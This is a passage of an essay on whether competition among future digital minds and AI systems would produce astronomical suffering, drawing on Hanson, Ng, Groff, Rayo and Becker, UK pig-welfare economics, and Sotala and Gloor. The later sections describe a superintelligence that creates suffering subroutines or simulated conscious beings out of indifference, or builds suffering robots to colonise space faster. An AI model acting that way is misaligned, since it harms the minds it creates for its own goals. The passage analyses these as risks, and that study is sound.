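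The most productive strategy might itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, in which case good agents could copy it only by doing what they most wanted to prevent. Suppose an economy run on the labour of suffering minds grew one percentage point a year faster than any other. Agents who refused to copy it would face the 920-year decline, while those who copied it would cause the suffering themselves, perhaps intending to stop once they had won. For anyone concerned about vast suffering, this is the most serious item on Carlsmith's list, because the suffering would occur whichever side won.

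Carlsmith does not show that such a strategy exists. He points out that the evidence for the success of free societies covers only about a century and a small sample of possible political systems. The race for space may be less of a worry in this respect, since probes are mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for minds, though an economy on a settled world would have far more.

Good agents may also have to protect dependants, such as biological humans, while their rivals have nobody to look after. Supporting humans would take few resources. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so reserving the Earth's share for humans would hardly slow a civilisation that used the rest. The greater problem is that a rival could threaten the dependants and extract concessions worth far more than the resources needed to support them.

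Checking that descendants share one's values also takes time. An agent that doesn't mind what its descendants want can skip the checks and adopt each new design at once. If the checks delay every improvement, they slow growth for as long as there are improvements to make. This would matter little if technology soon reached its limits, but could be decisive if technology kept improving for thousands of years.

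Finally, some agents may win because they never stop to think. An agent might run an economy full of suffering that it would reject on reflection. In a race to settle the stars, an agent that stopped to reflect before setting out would lose. If the Eudaimonians paused for 1,000 years while equally fast Locusts 10 light years away set out at once, the Locusts would reach every star first.

Agents with better aims could launch their probes at once and deliberate afterwards. Shulman's probes need only an instruction to await further orders, and even a million years of debate would use up only a ten-thousandth of a Sun-like star's ten-billion-year life. But waiting loses little only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Civilisations that launched before agreeing on any rules might be unable to stop a distant colony from becoming a Locust.

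### Will values and competition come apart?

Shulman's probes and Christiano's assumption share the idea that competition now shapes what people want but will eventually stop doing so. A sufficiently sophisticated agent would notice when acting on its values would weaken it, act as a more competitive agent would, and use what it gained to pursue its values later. Values would then no longer affect who wins, so competition would no longer change them. The goals that agents held at that point would determine the whole future.

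Advanced AI could make this possible for people too. In a later essay, Christiano described two rivals who let their AIs earn money and fight on their behalf while they work out what they want. He does not expect people to be able to keep their thinking completely separate from the competition. They need to talk to each other to think well, and any conversation gives a rival an opportunity to manipulate them. The contest may also end before the two have agreed how to treat the loser, and the winner then has less reason to be generous.

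Christiano also worries that separation could go too far. Competition currently weakens groups that reason badly, and without it they could spend vast resources on projects that nobody would like on reflection. In the discussion of his essay, one participant thought that people would lose more than half of the future's potential value by failing to think well. Another guessed that they would lose about 10% to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10% to mistakes that are harder to avoid.

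Those who expect an agent's values to keep affecting how well it competes argue that it is hard to win first and pursue those values later, because the agent must keep its values intact through every change it undergoes in the meantime. An agent that is happy for any descendant to hold power avoids much of this difficulty, so selection would favour values that tolerate some change. An AI that can redesign its own mind may find it harder to keep its values than a human does. History offers some support, since the most powerful societies today are not the ones that most strictly enforce conformity. Many colonies have broken away from their parent countries and still spread the parents' language and institutions further than obedient ones might have.

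Selection would favour tolerance of changing values only up to a point. An agent whose descendants were nothing like it would leave no lasting influence, so the most successful agents would probably keep their values fairly stable without fixing them completely. Agents near unclaimed resources would gain most from taking risks with new designs. On this view, a machine that wanted only paperclips for ever would also lose out, so one kind of worthless future is less likely. But a humane goal given to an AI today would be no more likely to survive.

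In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik argues that agents that care about results have strong reasons to stop their goals from drifting. But he thinks this looks very difficult in complicated systems, and is unsure whether a superintelligent civilisation would manage it. Even if it did, its goals might already have drifted far from those of people today. Error correction guarantees only that the written instructions stay the same, so a colony whose concepts had changed could read "promote welfare" correctly and mean something else by it.

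A lineage's chance of keeping its values depends heavily on how many steps it takes to spread. If it crosses 10 billion light years in jumps of 1,000 light years, it makes 10 million jumps. With a one in 10 million risk of losing its values at each jump, only 37% of lineages would still have them at the end. Keeping 99% would require a risk of one in a billion. If a civilisation instead launched probes directly at every galaxy, as Armstrong and Sandberg suggest, three generations of probes would be enough, and a 1% risk at each generation would leave 97% of lineages with their original values.

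Distance also makes mistakes hard to correct. Millidge says that a probe sent to a galaxy billions of light years away could exchange only a few messages with home over billions of years, and would otherwise have to think for itself. A mind that expected its probe to develop different goals would gain nothing from sending it. He concludes that how reliably minds can pass on their goals will limit how far any one set of values can spread. Agents that did not care what their descendants wanted could still send probes to galaxies beyond that limit.

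## Whether the surviving minds would suffer

Agents that do not care what their descendants want could end up running most of the settled universe. Claim 4 of the argument is that such agents, or the minds they use, are conscious and suffer. This does not follow from low income and selection alone, because how a life feels also depends on how the mind works.

For a population of similar minds, a simple formula separates the factors:

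W = Nq(b − fh)

Here *W* is total welfare, *N* is the number of minds and *q* is the share of them that are conscious. The hedonic baseline *b* is the level around which a mind's experience varies, with zero meaning neither good nor bad. The last term covers pain, failure and dying, where *f* is the share of time a mind spends in such states and *h* is how far they fall below the baseline. If a mind spends a tenth of its time 10 units below its baseline, its average falls by 1, so its life is good overall if the baseline is 2 and bad overall if the baseline is 0.

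Malthusian reasoning implies that *N* will be large. Anyone who expects vast suffering needs a further reason to think that *b* will be low, or that *f* and *h* will be high.

### Death when resources run short

The most familiar reason to expect suffering is early death. Ng's *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) proposed a science of animal welfare and argued that most animals capable of feeling probably have bad lives. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a brood, and a common scallop produces about two million in one spawning. If the population is stable, only about one daughter per mother survives to breed. Most of the others starve or get eaten. In many species only the strongest few males mate, so many surviving males also miss out on mating, which Ng considers a major source of enjoyment for animals.

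Hanson's race for space has a similar ratio of failures to successes. In the worked example of the frontier, a colony launches 22,000 seeds for each one that founds another colony. One commenter on Shulman's post about the race asked what would follow if every failed probe felt something like death by starvation when its energy ran out. Shulman replied that probes have so little room for computation that their feelings would be a tiny part of the total, even if they were as bad as possible. This is a good reply if the Eudaimonians win, because they go on to fill star systems with happy people. It is weaker if Locusts win, because they might create no happiness to outweigh the probes' suffering.

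However, a Malthusian population can live at subsistence without most of its members dying young. Malthus distinguished between checks that raise the death rate and checks that lower the birth rate. Bullfrogs face the first kind, while Hanson's emulations mostly face the second, because lenders stop paying for new copies once a copy can no longer earn its running cost.

Ng uses an example to show how much this matters. Suppose each survivor has a lifetime welfare of 2 and each animal that dies young has −1. A parent with ten offspring, of which three survive, adds 6 − 7 = −1 to the total. A parent with five offspring, of which two survive, adds 4 − 3 = 1. The total becomes positive because fewer animals die young, even though no individual's life is better. Using a standard model of competing species, Ng also argues that lower birth rates need not reduce the number of animals alive once populations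 settle.

Hanson's "spurs" complicate the comparison, since each ends or retires when its task is done. This may resemble death or the loss of a day's memories, depending on how the spur regards it. A spur that dreaded its end would probably work badly, so employers would have a reason to copy people who don't mind.

### Minds that ignore their own feelings

Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who writes about consciousness, defines a "pure replicator" as an intelligence that does not care whether its own conscious states, or anyone else's, are good or bad. It puts everything into survival and reproduction, "even at the cost of continuous suffering to themselves or others". Its main advantage is that it diverts no resources to making the world better.

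A pure replicator would use pain as motivation if that let it grow 1% faster, and would use pleasure if that were faster still. Its indifference to suffering removes a safeguard but gives no reason for suffering to arise. Suffering would be favored only if painful motivation worked better or used fewer resources than pleasant motivation. The best-known attempt to explain why it might is Ng's model of how evolution produced feelings.

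### Ng's model

Ng starts by asking why animals suffer at all, since a creature that felt slight pleasure when starving and great pleasure when eating would still look for food. He answers that strong feelings use energy and tissue, and that each additional unit of feeling probably uses more than the one before. If so, a mixture of reward and punishment motivates an animal using the least energy and tissue.

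Suppose the strength of a feeling equals the square root of the resources it uses. A reward of 1 and a punishment of 1 together use 2 units and create a gap of 2 between success and failure. A reward of 2 with no punishment creates the same gap but uses 4 units. Ng argues that behaviour depends on the gap, because a bigger gap makes an animal try harder, even if the animal is fully rational and takes its chances of success into account.

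He then allows for failures to outnumber successes. Let *n* be the number of animals that fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds. A successful animal gets enjoyment *E*, which costs C_E, and a failing one gets suffering *S*, which costs C_S. Natural selection should then favour the design that solves this problem:

maximise E(C_E) + S(C_S), subject to C_E + nC_S = constant

At the best point, the slopes of the two functions satisfy

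nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S)

With *n* failures for every success, adding a unit of resources to each failure uses *n* units, so it must produce *n* times as much feeling as adding one unit to a success. If each additional unit produces less feeling than the last, each failure must get fewer resources than each success. Each failing animal therefore suffers less than each successful one enjoys, provided that enjoyment and suffering depend on resources in the same way. Ng calls this "God-made fairness" between species, since animals that are more likely to fail have less to lose from failing.

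From a diagram, he then concluded that even though each failure hurts less, the failures together contain more suffering than the successes contain enjoyment, so *nS* is greater than *E*. He named this controversial conclusion the Buddhist Premise.

### The correction

In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff and Ng (2019) showed that the last step does not follow. They kept the rest of the model and gave a counterexample in which feeling equals cost raised to the power of 3/4. Returns still diminish, as Ng had assumed, but with *n* failures for every success, each success enjoys *n*³ times as much as each failure suffers. With ten failures for every success, that ratio is 1,000, so total enjoyment is 100 times total suffering.

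For any power *k* between 0 and 1, total suffering divided by total enjoyment is

n^((1 − 2k)/(1 − k))

| Power (k) | Suffering ÷ enjoyment, 10 failures per success | Suffering ÷ enjoyment, 1,000 failures per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

A high failure rate makes the imbalance larger, whichever way it runs, but *k* determines whether suffering predominates. At least in this model, the fact that a species produces huge numbers of young that soon die is therefore not enough to show that it does.

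Groff and Ng also derive a general condition. Since *n* equals S′/E′ at the best point, the claim that *nS* is greater than *E* becomes

S × S′ > E × E′

Each side of the inequality is half the slope of the squared function. Failures get less spending than successes, so the inequality is sure to hold if the square of the function, and not just the function itself, flattens out as spending rises. Psychologists have found that animals and people get used to repeated stimuli, which suggests that feeling has diminishing returns. Groff and Ng found no evidence about the square, and concluded that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect either suffering or enjoyment to predominate.

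They illustrate the model with a logarithmic function, which has some support from research on perception. People notice the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres about as easily as the difference between 100 and 110. Suppose the intensity of a feeling is ln(C + 1), where C is the resources an animal uses to produce it, and ten animals fail for each one that succeeds. The balance of enjoyment and suffering then depends on the resources available. With an average of 1 unit per animal, the successful animal's enjoyment is 2.4 and the ten failures' total suffering is 0.95. With an average of 2, the figures are 2.8 and 5.0.

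Groff and Ng suggest that a larger budget might mean more intense experience, so minds with more intense feelings could lean towards suffering. They add that this may not hold, because a larger brain may also need more resources to produce the same feeling. In a blog post about the work, *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* (2019), Groff warned that both the old and new models are probably deeply flawed. Ecosystems keep changing, evolution depends on its history, and philosophers disagree about what counts as suffering or enjoyment.

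### What wild animals are evidence for

Writers on wild animals had cited Ng's 1995 result to support the view that nature contains more suffering than happiness, but Groff and Ng recommend a more agnostic position. The correction does not refute Ng's simpler argument. An animal that hatches, goes hungry and gets eaten within days probably has a bad life, and there are a great many such animals. The strength of this argument depends on whether hatchlings are conscious and how intensely they feel. Groff and Ng think very short lives may reduce the suffering of species with huge broods, as one would expect from the trade-off in the model.

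Ng's model also assumes that feelings exist to reward success and punish failure. Groff and Ng mention other possibilities, such as that feelings mainly help an animal concentrate on threats and opportunities. In that case, how often the animal needs to concentrate would matter more than how often it fails.

Blind selection can produce suffering, as it has in wild animals, but wild animals are a poor guide to the balance of pleasure and suffering among future minds. That balance is unknown even in nature, and the quantities that determine it in the model could be completely different for software. A programmer may be able to make a mind's pleasure use no more resources than its neutral states, and the number of failures per success would depend on whether lenders or famines limit the population.

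### Contented workers

Hanson holds that minds at subsistence need not be miserable. He expects competition to favour people who like their work, since they tend to do it better. The workers would also be copies of people who agreed to be copied.

This gives two reasons for optimism, but the second is weaker than it looks, because a mind can strongly want to go on living without feeling much pleasure. Animals flee predators whether or not their lives contain more enjoyment than pain, because those that didn't flee left few descendants. Copying might similarly favour emulations that are ambitious, afraid of death or eager to have many copies, and some of them would accept lives that felt bad for most of the day.

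Liking the work protects emulations more directly, because it affects how they feel for most of the day. In a critical 2016 review on Econlib, Caplan thought that selection for it would go much further than Hanson allowed. Hanson often predicts how emulations will behave from what typical humans do, but he also says that nearly all emulations will be copies of a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan asked why they wouldn't be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. He meant this as an objection to Hanson's detailed predictions, and he thought Hanson's attempts to reassure readers about the future consistently backfire. But if Caplan is right about who gets copied, emulations might be happier at work than the ones Hanson describes.

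Whether these minds would suffer depends a lot on whether uncomplaining workers are also content. An employer can see whether a worker complains, slows down or resigns, but can only guess how the worker feels. If two emulations do equally good work and one is secretly miserable, employers have no commercial reason to prefer the other. Caplan's uncomplaining workaholics would be content only if people who don't complain usually feel fine. That is plausible for ordinary humans, but it could stop being true once engineers began adjusting minds to remove complaints.

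Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* was friendlier than Caplan's. In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that Alexander accepted nearly all of the book's claims about what would happen if cheap emulations were the next big social change. Hanson thought they disagreed about two side topics on which he claimed less expertise, including how likely the scenario is. Their exchange therefore gives little reason to doubt the economics of Hanson's scenario. But a correct forecast of wages and the number of workers would not settle how those workers feel, so Caplan's question about who gets copied matters more here.

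### Happiness as an adjustable signal

Work on the evolution of happiness gives another reason to distinguish poverty from misery. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool that helps a creature compare its options. In their main example, a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit picks the strategy with the highest expected happiness, and evolution favours whichever way of producing happiness leads to the most fruit.

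In this model, a brain can produce happiness only within a certain range, and it cannot tell two options apart if their expected happiness is nearly the same. The best design therefore uses the whole range where it helps most. In the draft that Rayo and Becker circulated in 2005, the forager feels full happiness when the harvest reaches what he could expect from doing his best, and none when it falls short. They compare this to an eye, which adjusts its pupil to the available light so that it can still detect small differences.

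Expectations change with circumstances, so the threshold must change too. In one version it equals the previous day's harvest. A forager who used to collect ten pieces of fruit a day and now finds four has a bad first day. After that he compares each day's harvest with four, and if luck is symmetrical he is happy half the time, just as before. Average happiness is therefore the same at every level of income. Rayo and Becker extend this to comparisons with neighbours, so a person minds a neighbour's wealth less if the neighbour has always been rich.

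If emulations felt this way, a long period at subsistence would be no worse for them than a long period of plenty, though a fall from plenty to subsistence would hurt. The model also gives a reason to doubt that competition would keep minds in constant agony, since a signal that never changes cannot guide choices, although evolved signals can malfunction, as chronic pain shows.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. First, Rayo and Becker discuss studies in which income has little effect on reported happiness once people have met their basic needs, but people at subsistence only just meet those needs. Second, Groff and Ng cite survey research in which life satisfaction rises steadily with the logarithm of income. If that is right, each halving of income lowers satisfaction by about the same amount, and people never fully adapt. Groff and Ng caution that survey answers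 may not reflect how people feel from day to day. Human surveys are even weaker evidence about digital minds, which need not have bodies that go hungry.

The model also doesn't determine whether average happiness is above or below zero. Rayo and Becker's results hold for any finite range of happiness, so they set its ends at 0 and 1 for convenience. The forager would collect the same amount of fruit whether the range ran from agony to mild relief or from contentment to joy.

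### When the baseline has a cost

Any agent that chooses the option with the highest expected feeling makes the same choices if all its feelings shift by the same amount. If its three options feel like 2, 5 and 9, subtracting 10 from each gives −8, −5 and −1, and the third is still the best. Both versions of the agent behave identically, so competition between them cannot favour either. In Price's equation, the baseline level of feeling has no covariance with fitness, so its average changes only if successors differ systematically from their predecessors.

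If this inference is right, competition determines how many minds exist and what they do, while someone or something else determines whether their lives are good. The inference holds only if the baseline has no effect on an agent's growth, and even a small effect could undermine it. If a lower baseline added 0.01 percentage points a year to growth, minds that had it would go from 1% of the total to 99% in about 92,000 years. That is long compared with recorded history but short compared with the time needed to settle distant galaxies.

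Feelings may take energy to produce. In Ng's model, strong pleasure and strong pain both use resources, which is his explanation for why animals feel neutral most of the time. Selection would then pull the baseline towards zero from either direction. Rayo and Becker consider a similar case, in which some middle level of happiness is best for the body and departures from it are harmful. However, if pain took fewer resources to produce than an equal amount of pleasure, selection would tend to rely more on pain.

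Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considered advanced computers that could produce feelings with very little energy. According to Knutsson (2017), he argued that a joule could produce as many units of pleasure as of pain. Groff and Ng point out that a loss is more likely than a gain of the same size to decide whether an animal survives. Animals could therefore react more strongly to losses even if pain and pleasure took the same energy to produce, which might explain why the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. Software designers need not copy this imbalance.

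Critics question what "equal" means here. According to one participant in an online discussion, Shulman proposed treating a pain and a pleasure as equally intense when one is morally indifferent between having both and having neither. The participant objected that this builds a moral judgement into the unit of measurement. Someone who would need ten hours of bliss to make up for one hour of torture would count that hour as ten units of pain. If an hour of each used the same energy, a unit of pain would then take less energy to produce than a unit of pleasure. The Center for Reducing Suffering makes a more basic objection, that if people mainly act to relieve needs and desires, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment. The baseline could then never rise above zero, and the best possible future would be one without suffering.

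The baseline can also affect growth when workers are able to leave. A worker who can refuse to be copied, or stop running, compares life with the alternative, so subtracting 10 from every option within that life can change what the worker does. If emulations are free to quit, their owners have a reason to keep their lives at least tolerable. This protection disappears if a mind cannot leave, or if engineers have removed its desire to leave.

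Mood may also affect performance. Groff and Ng mention that strong feelings can overwhelm or distract an animal, and a miserable programmer may write bad code. A contented programmer might stop looking for improvements, but the moving threshold in Rayo and Becker's model prevents this without making the average mood bad. This suggests that a mildly positive baseline could be slightly more productive than a negative one, at least in minds that resemble ours. Nobody has measured such effects in minds designed from scratch.

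Tomasik has discussed whether designers could make artificial minds that run on "gradients of bliss", meaning differences between good and better feelings, with no pain. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he offers several speculative reasons why animals have both pleasure and pain, and says he remains very confused about the question. Even if gradients of bliss are possible, he thinks it unlikely that our robot descendants would care enough about others to use them. This is a strong objection to relying on goodwill, but it matters less if pleasant motivation works just as well and early designers happen to choose it, because later copies would then inherit it without anyone having to care.

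### Life in a locust world

In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith asked what a world of agents that value growth for its own sake would be like. One common view is that competition would gradually remove consciousness because it is unproductive. Another is that such a world would contain a great deal of suffering. Carlsmith thinks the world may be better than either view suggests.

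Locusts have to build spaceships, solve new problems and defeat other capable agents, so most of them would probably need to be highly intelligent. If any mind that models itself and the world is conscious, a locust world would be full of conscious beings. Carlsmith regards this as an open question. An audience member suggested that a superintelligence could instead release a simple blight in each galaxy it reached. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible but thought blights would eventually have to outsmart rivals, at least where competition was intense.

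He went through other goods in the same way:

- **Pleasure** might come with getting what one wants, and locusts would often get what they want. He found this less convincing than the case for consciousness.
- **Beauty** might come with good function, as some people believe, though he remarked that missiles are not especially beautiful.
- **Cooperation** could survive because it pays, but it would not extend to the weak.
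- **Variety** might be greater than people imagine, since rival strategies could keep changing like species in an ecosystem.

Carlsmith compared such a world to nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling. He still thought unlimited competition was likely enough to be really bad that nobody should simply let it happen.

Even if his suggestion about consciousness is right, the future is not necessarily better. More consciousness means more good lives only if locusts have a positive baseline. If their baseline is negative, an unconscious world such as Bostrom's society of mindless outsourcers would be a much safer outcome for anyone concerned about suffering.

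### How the total changes sign

In a varied population, the share of minds that are conscious can change whether total welfare is positive or negative, whereas in the formula at the start it changes only the size of the total. Suppose an economy has 100,000 managers, all conscious and each with an average welfare of 4, and 900,000 specialised workers, who may or may not be conscious. Each worker spends a tenth of its time in states 10 units below its baseline, so its average welfare is its baseline minus 1. The table shows total welfare in thousands of units.

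| Workers' baseline | 10% of workers conscious | 50% conscious | 100% conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 490 | 850 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 355 | 175 | −50 |
| 0 | 310 | −50 | −500 |
| −1 | 220 | −500 | −1,400 |

The total becomes negative once more than 44% of workers are conscious if the baseline is 0, or more than 22% if it is −1. If workers spent a fifth of their time in bad states instead of a tenth, the figures in each row would change as if its baseline were 1 lower.

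The total can also be positive when there is a great deal of misery. In the cell with a baseline of 0 and 10% of workers conscious, 90,000 workers have bad lives, although the managers' happiness outweighs their suffering. In a civilisation of 10^30 minds with the same proportions, 9 × 10^28 would have bad lives. That would be an s-risk by the usual definition, even though the total would be strongly positive.

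If workers respond only to the 10-unit gap between ordinary and bad states, and unconscious workers perform as well as conscious ones, output is the same in every cell of the table. Rival economies in opposite corners would then grow equally fast, so competition would not favor either. The outcome would depend on which kinds of mind the economy started with, though the two economies could also coexist indefinitely.

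The experiences of a vast population could depend on a few early minds or designs. In Hanson's economy, copies of about a thousand people do most of the work, so those people's temperaments, and the side effects of any adjustments to their minds, could set the baseline for how trillions of copies feel. For AI systems that are not copies of humans, the comparable factor is how developers motivate the first successful designs. If those designs were conscious, training them by punishment might cause suffering in every later version trained the same way, even if an equally effective method had been available.

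Christiano remarked in an online discussion that, if one cares about total welfare, emulations' preferences matter much more than their feelings, because the emulations will shape later generations many orders of magnitude larger than their own. This is right if those generations can still revise their emotional baseline and want to. A population that could rewrite its own feelings and cared about them would not need to keep a negative baseline that served no purpose. Pure replicators could also rewrite their feelings, but would have no motive to unless the change made them grow faster.

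## Suffering among minds that are used as tools

Competition could produce misery even if none of the competitors were miserable, because their work might be done by other minds whose pain they ignore. Preventing that pain usually takes resources, and competitors who don't spend them can undercut those who do.

### What welfare adds to costs

Suppose two companies sell the same service, performed by digital workers that may be able to suffer. Each worker costs either company 100p an hour to run. One company spends another 6p an hour per worker on checking for distress and avoiding painful training methods. The other spends nothing on this, and customers can't tell the difference.

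| Price per hour | Careful company's profit | Careless company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 110p | 4p | 10p |
| 106p | 0p | 6p |
| 103p | −3p | 3p |

At 110p both companies can stay in business, but the careless one has more money to expand with. If each reinvests its whole profit once a year, the careless company grows by 10% a year and the careful one by 3.8%. If they started at the same size, the careful company would have less than a quarter of the trade after 20 years. The careless company could also cut its price to 103p. Its rival would then have to drop the checks, find customers who will pay more, or close, even though nobody in this example wants the workers to suffer.

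The careful company would be safe if its customers paid 6p extra for work by well-treated minds, or if well-treated minds got 6% more done. A rule that made both companies pay would also protect it.

### British pigs after 1999

From 1 January 1999, the UK banned sow stalls, which are too narrow for a pregnant pig to turn round in, and tethers, which tie her in place. Farmers had to keep their sows in groups, which took twice the space per animal and more straw, feed and labour. *The English pig industry* (2009), a report by the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, gives three estimates of the ban's lasting cost. BPEX, the industry's own body, put it at 6.4p per kilogram of meat, about 6% of the cost of production. Compassion in World Farming, a campaign group, put it at 2p. The RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, said there was no lasting cost once farmers had paid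 for the new buildings.

Most of the European Union still allowed stalls. In Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, the agriculture minister accepted that the ban added a cost that producers elsewhere in the free European market did not have to meet. Another minister explained in Hansard (1999) that the UK could not keep their meat out, because banning imports from stall systems would have breached its EU and World Trade Organization obligations.

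The table uses figures from the UK government's *Agriculture in the United Kingdom 2008*. Weights are in thousands of tonnes, and those for 2008 are provisional.

| | Average of 1997–99 | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs (thousands) | 7,834 | 5,159 | 4,714 |
| Home production | 1,087 | 679 | 703 |
| Imports | 493 | 810 | 813 |
| Exports | 266 | 110 | 139 |
| Home production as a share of supply | 83% | 49% | 51% |

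Total supply rose by about 5%, so people did not stop eating pork. Home production fell by 35% and imports rose by 65%, which is consistent with undercutting. But British pig farmers had several other problems in the same years.

Prices had already collapsed in 1998, before the ban took effect. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Consideration of Evidence* traces the crisis to disease outbreaks abroad, which cut herds in Taiwan and the Netherlands and led the industry to over-correct. Davies's *Plea for urgent action to help pig producers* reports that the National Farmers' Union blamed the resulting global oversupply, a strong pound and welfare costs. A strong pound makes imports cheaper whatever the welfare rules are. Swine fever followed in 2000 and foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, closing export markets. A table in Hansard shows that UK pork exports fell from 208,000 tonnes in 2000 to 39,000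 in 2001. Feed prices then rose sharply in 2007.

The same table shows that British farmers were losing their home market well before the ban. They supplied 89% of its pork in 1990, 77% in 1998 and 65% in 2000. Their share fell as much in the two years after the ban as in the eight years before it. That fits the undercutting explanation, but the fall in prices and the strong pound could also explain why the decline sped up.

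The ban explains only part of the difference in production costs between the UK and Denmark. In 2006 a kilogram of pigmeat cost 108.2p to produce in the UK and 91.3p in Denmark, a gap of 16.9p. The ban accounted for less than two-fifths of that gap even on the industry's estimate, and for about an eighth on the campaigners' estimate. Danish sows also raised more piglets, 25.9 a year against 21.4 in the UK.

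The industry also had to pay for conversion. When Parliament agreed to the ban in 1991, the government expected this to cost about £9 million, but the magazine *Pig World* later put the cost at £323 million. The higher figure is more plausible. An independent advisory council estimated that conversion cost £400 to £700 per sow, and the UK had about 780,000 breeding sows in 1999, so converting places for all of them would have cost £312 million to £546 million.

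The MPs on the committee concluded that banning stalls long before most of the EU did was a significant factor in driving many farms out of business. Much of their evidence came from the industry, and the government had no analysis of how the ban was affecting production costs. The ban seems to have done real damage, though probably less than disease, prices and lower productivity combined.

Competition shrank the share of pork produced under the standard. It did not lower the standard itself, because farmers could not legally go back to stalls. Sows abroad, many of them probably in stalls, had in effect replaced some of the sows that used to live in Britain. In 2008, British farms still produced about half as much pigmeat as the country used, all of it on farms without stalls.

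### How the standard spread

The rest of the EU had cheaper systems but eventually adopted most of the British standard, even though British farmers were losing ground. In early 1999 the EU had agreed to phase out tethers but had set no date for ending stalls. The British government had pressed for stricter rules, and the EU later banned tethers from 2006 and stalls from 2013, except in the first four weeks after mating.

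Some British supermarkets extended the standard abroad sooner, through contracts that required Danish farmers to raise pigs for the UK market to UK standards. BPEX's Danish sources put the extra cost at 5p to 6p per kilogram. Buyers were therefore paying for welfare, which is one way the careful company in the example survives.

Strict welfare rules also don't always make production expensive. Dutch rules went beyond the EU minimum, yet Dutch farmers produced a kilogram for 87.2p, even less than the Danes.

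The spread was slow, with fourteen years between the two stall bans, and it was incomplete. Pig World reported that after an inquiry in 2015, MPs were still asking the government to see that every EU country enforced the ban, because some had not complied. The process also depended on voters and shoppers who cared about pigs. They would find it harder to protect digital workers, because a company could move its computing to a country without welfare rules much faster than farmers can move a herd.

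### Subroutines and simulations

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses two main possibilities for what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, might do with minds it used as tools.

One risk is that parts of a larger system could suffer. Sotala and Gloor call these parts suffering subroutines, and their examples include worker robots and software agents that a superintelligence builds for particular jobs. Pain evolved to steer animals away from harm, so they suggest it might be the simplest way to do this, though an AI could choose from many more designs than evolution could. Humans evolved empathy for reasons that might not apply to such an AI, so it might have no motive to avoid painful methods if they were the most efficient.

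They also explain how workers might feel bad without ever feeling good. According to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as fleeing in fear, while positive ones encourage open-ended activity such as play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that met all its workers' needs and wanted to stay in control might have little use for workers who built up their own resources. This explanation holds only if Fredrickson's hypothesis is right and the workers have nothing new to learn.

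An AI could also simulate conscious beings, which Bostrom calls mind crime. It might create detailed copies of humans to study their psychology, then delete them. It might also rerun the evolution of life to estimate how often intelligent civilisations arise, repeating the suffering of wild animals each time. Sotala and Gloor add a more commercial case, in which people play games in simulated worlds full of sentient characters. Players today often kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, so the victims could greatly outnumber the players.

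Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that one star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a million suffered, that would be 10^19 suffering minds, about 140 million times the number of land animals people kill for meat each year.

It is much less clear how likely any of this is. Sotala and Gloor claim that s-risks are about as probable as human extinction, but they give no figures for either and argue mostly by describing ways s-risks could happen. DiGiovanni judges the worst s-risks to be much less likely than extinction. Neither claim is based on a calculation, but they could both be true, because s-risks include many outcomes that are far from the worst.

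They argue more broadly that competition pushes civilisation in more or less random directions, that most random changes are bad for things people value, and that bad experiences tend to have stronger lasting effects than good ones. They say this suggests large-scale suffering but does not guarantee it. They also report a reply by Ben West, who thinks people are usually lazy rather than cruel. He argues that if meat grown from cells became cheaper than factory farming, the desire for efficiency would remove the suffering, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves. In the example of the two companies, efficiency would likewise remove the suffering if the painless method were also cheaper. West accepts that efficiency could still lead to suffering elsewhere, including in simulated games.

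Sotala and Gloor leave open what a system needs in order to suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create vast numbers of suffering programs by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, it might create few.

Much of this suffering could happen without competition. A single AI that controlled everything might create suffering minds because it did not care about them. Even an AI that wanted to maximise happiness might build suffering robots to settle space sooner, if it believed an estimate that each second of delay loses 10^14 possible lives. Competition adds to the danger by penalising owners who do care and would otherwise choose a gentler method.

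### When minds are cheap

The careless company gains little if a decent life for a digital worker costs little, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives reasons to think it could. A digital mind needs no housing or transport and does not fall ill or grow old. In the paper's illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. Digital minds could also enjoy more than humans do. Hunger limits the pleasure people get from food, and boredom wears down most other pleasures. Engineers could remove those limits from new minds more easily than from human brains, and could leave out many sources of pain.

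Suppose that keeping a worker content cost an extra 0.1p an hour instead of 6p. At a price of 110p, the careless company would grow only about 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the careful one, and careful companies would take about 9,200 years to fall from 99% of the trade to 1%. Competition therefore puts little pressure on companies to avoid very small welfare costs, although a company might still not bother to spend even 0.1p.

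Shulman and Bostrom wrote mainly about the problem that digital minds might have such strong claims to resources that humans would lose out. They also point out that the efficiency behind those claims could produce misery using very few resources. They suggest that humans and digital minds could agree to limit this potential for misery, even if humans had to give something up.

Better design would not reduce one possible harm, the early deletion of minds. Keeping an old mind running takes hardware that a newer mind could use to earn more. Shulman and Bostrom expect this to create pressure to delete obsolete minds often and replace them at once with the latest version. If a billion minds were running at any time and each lasted a week, there would be 52 billion deletions a year. Whether that would be a great harm depends on how bad it is to die when one could have lived much longer. As with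 Hanson's spurs, the deletions would involve suffering only if the minds dreaded them or died painfully.

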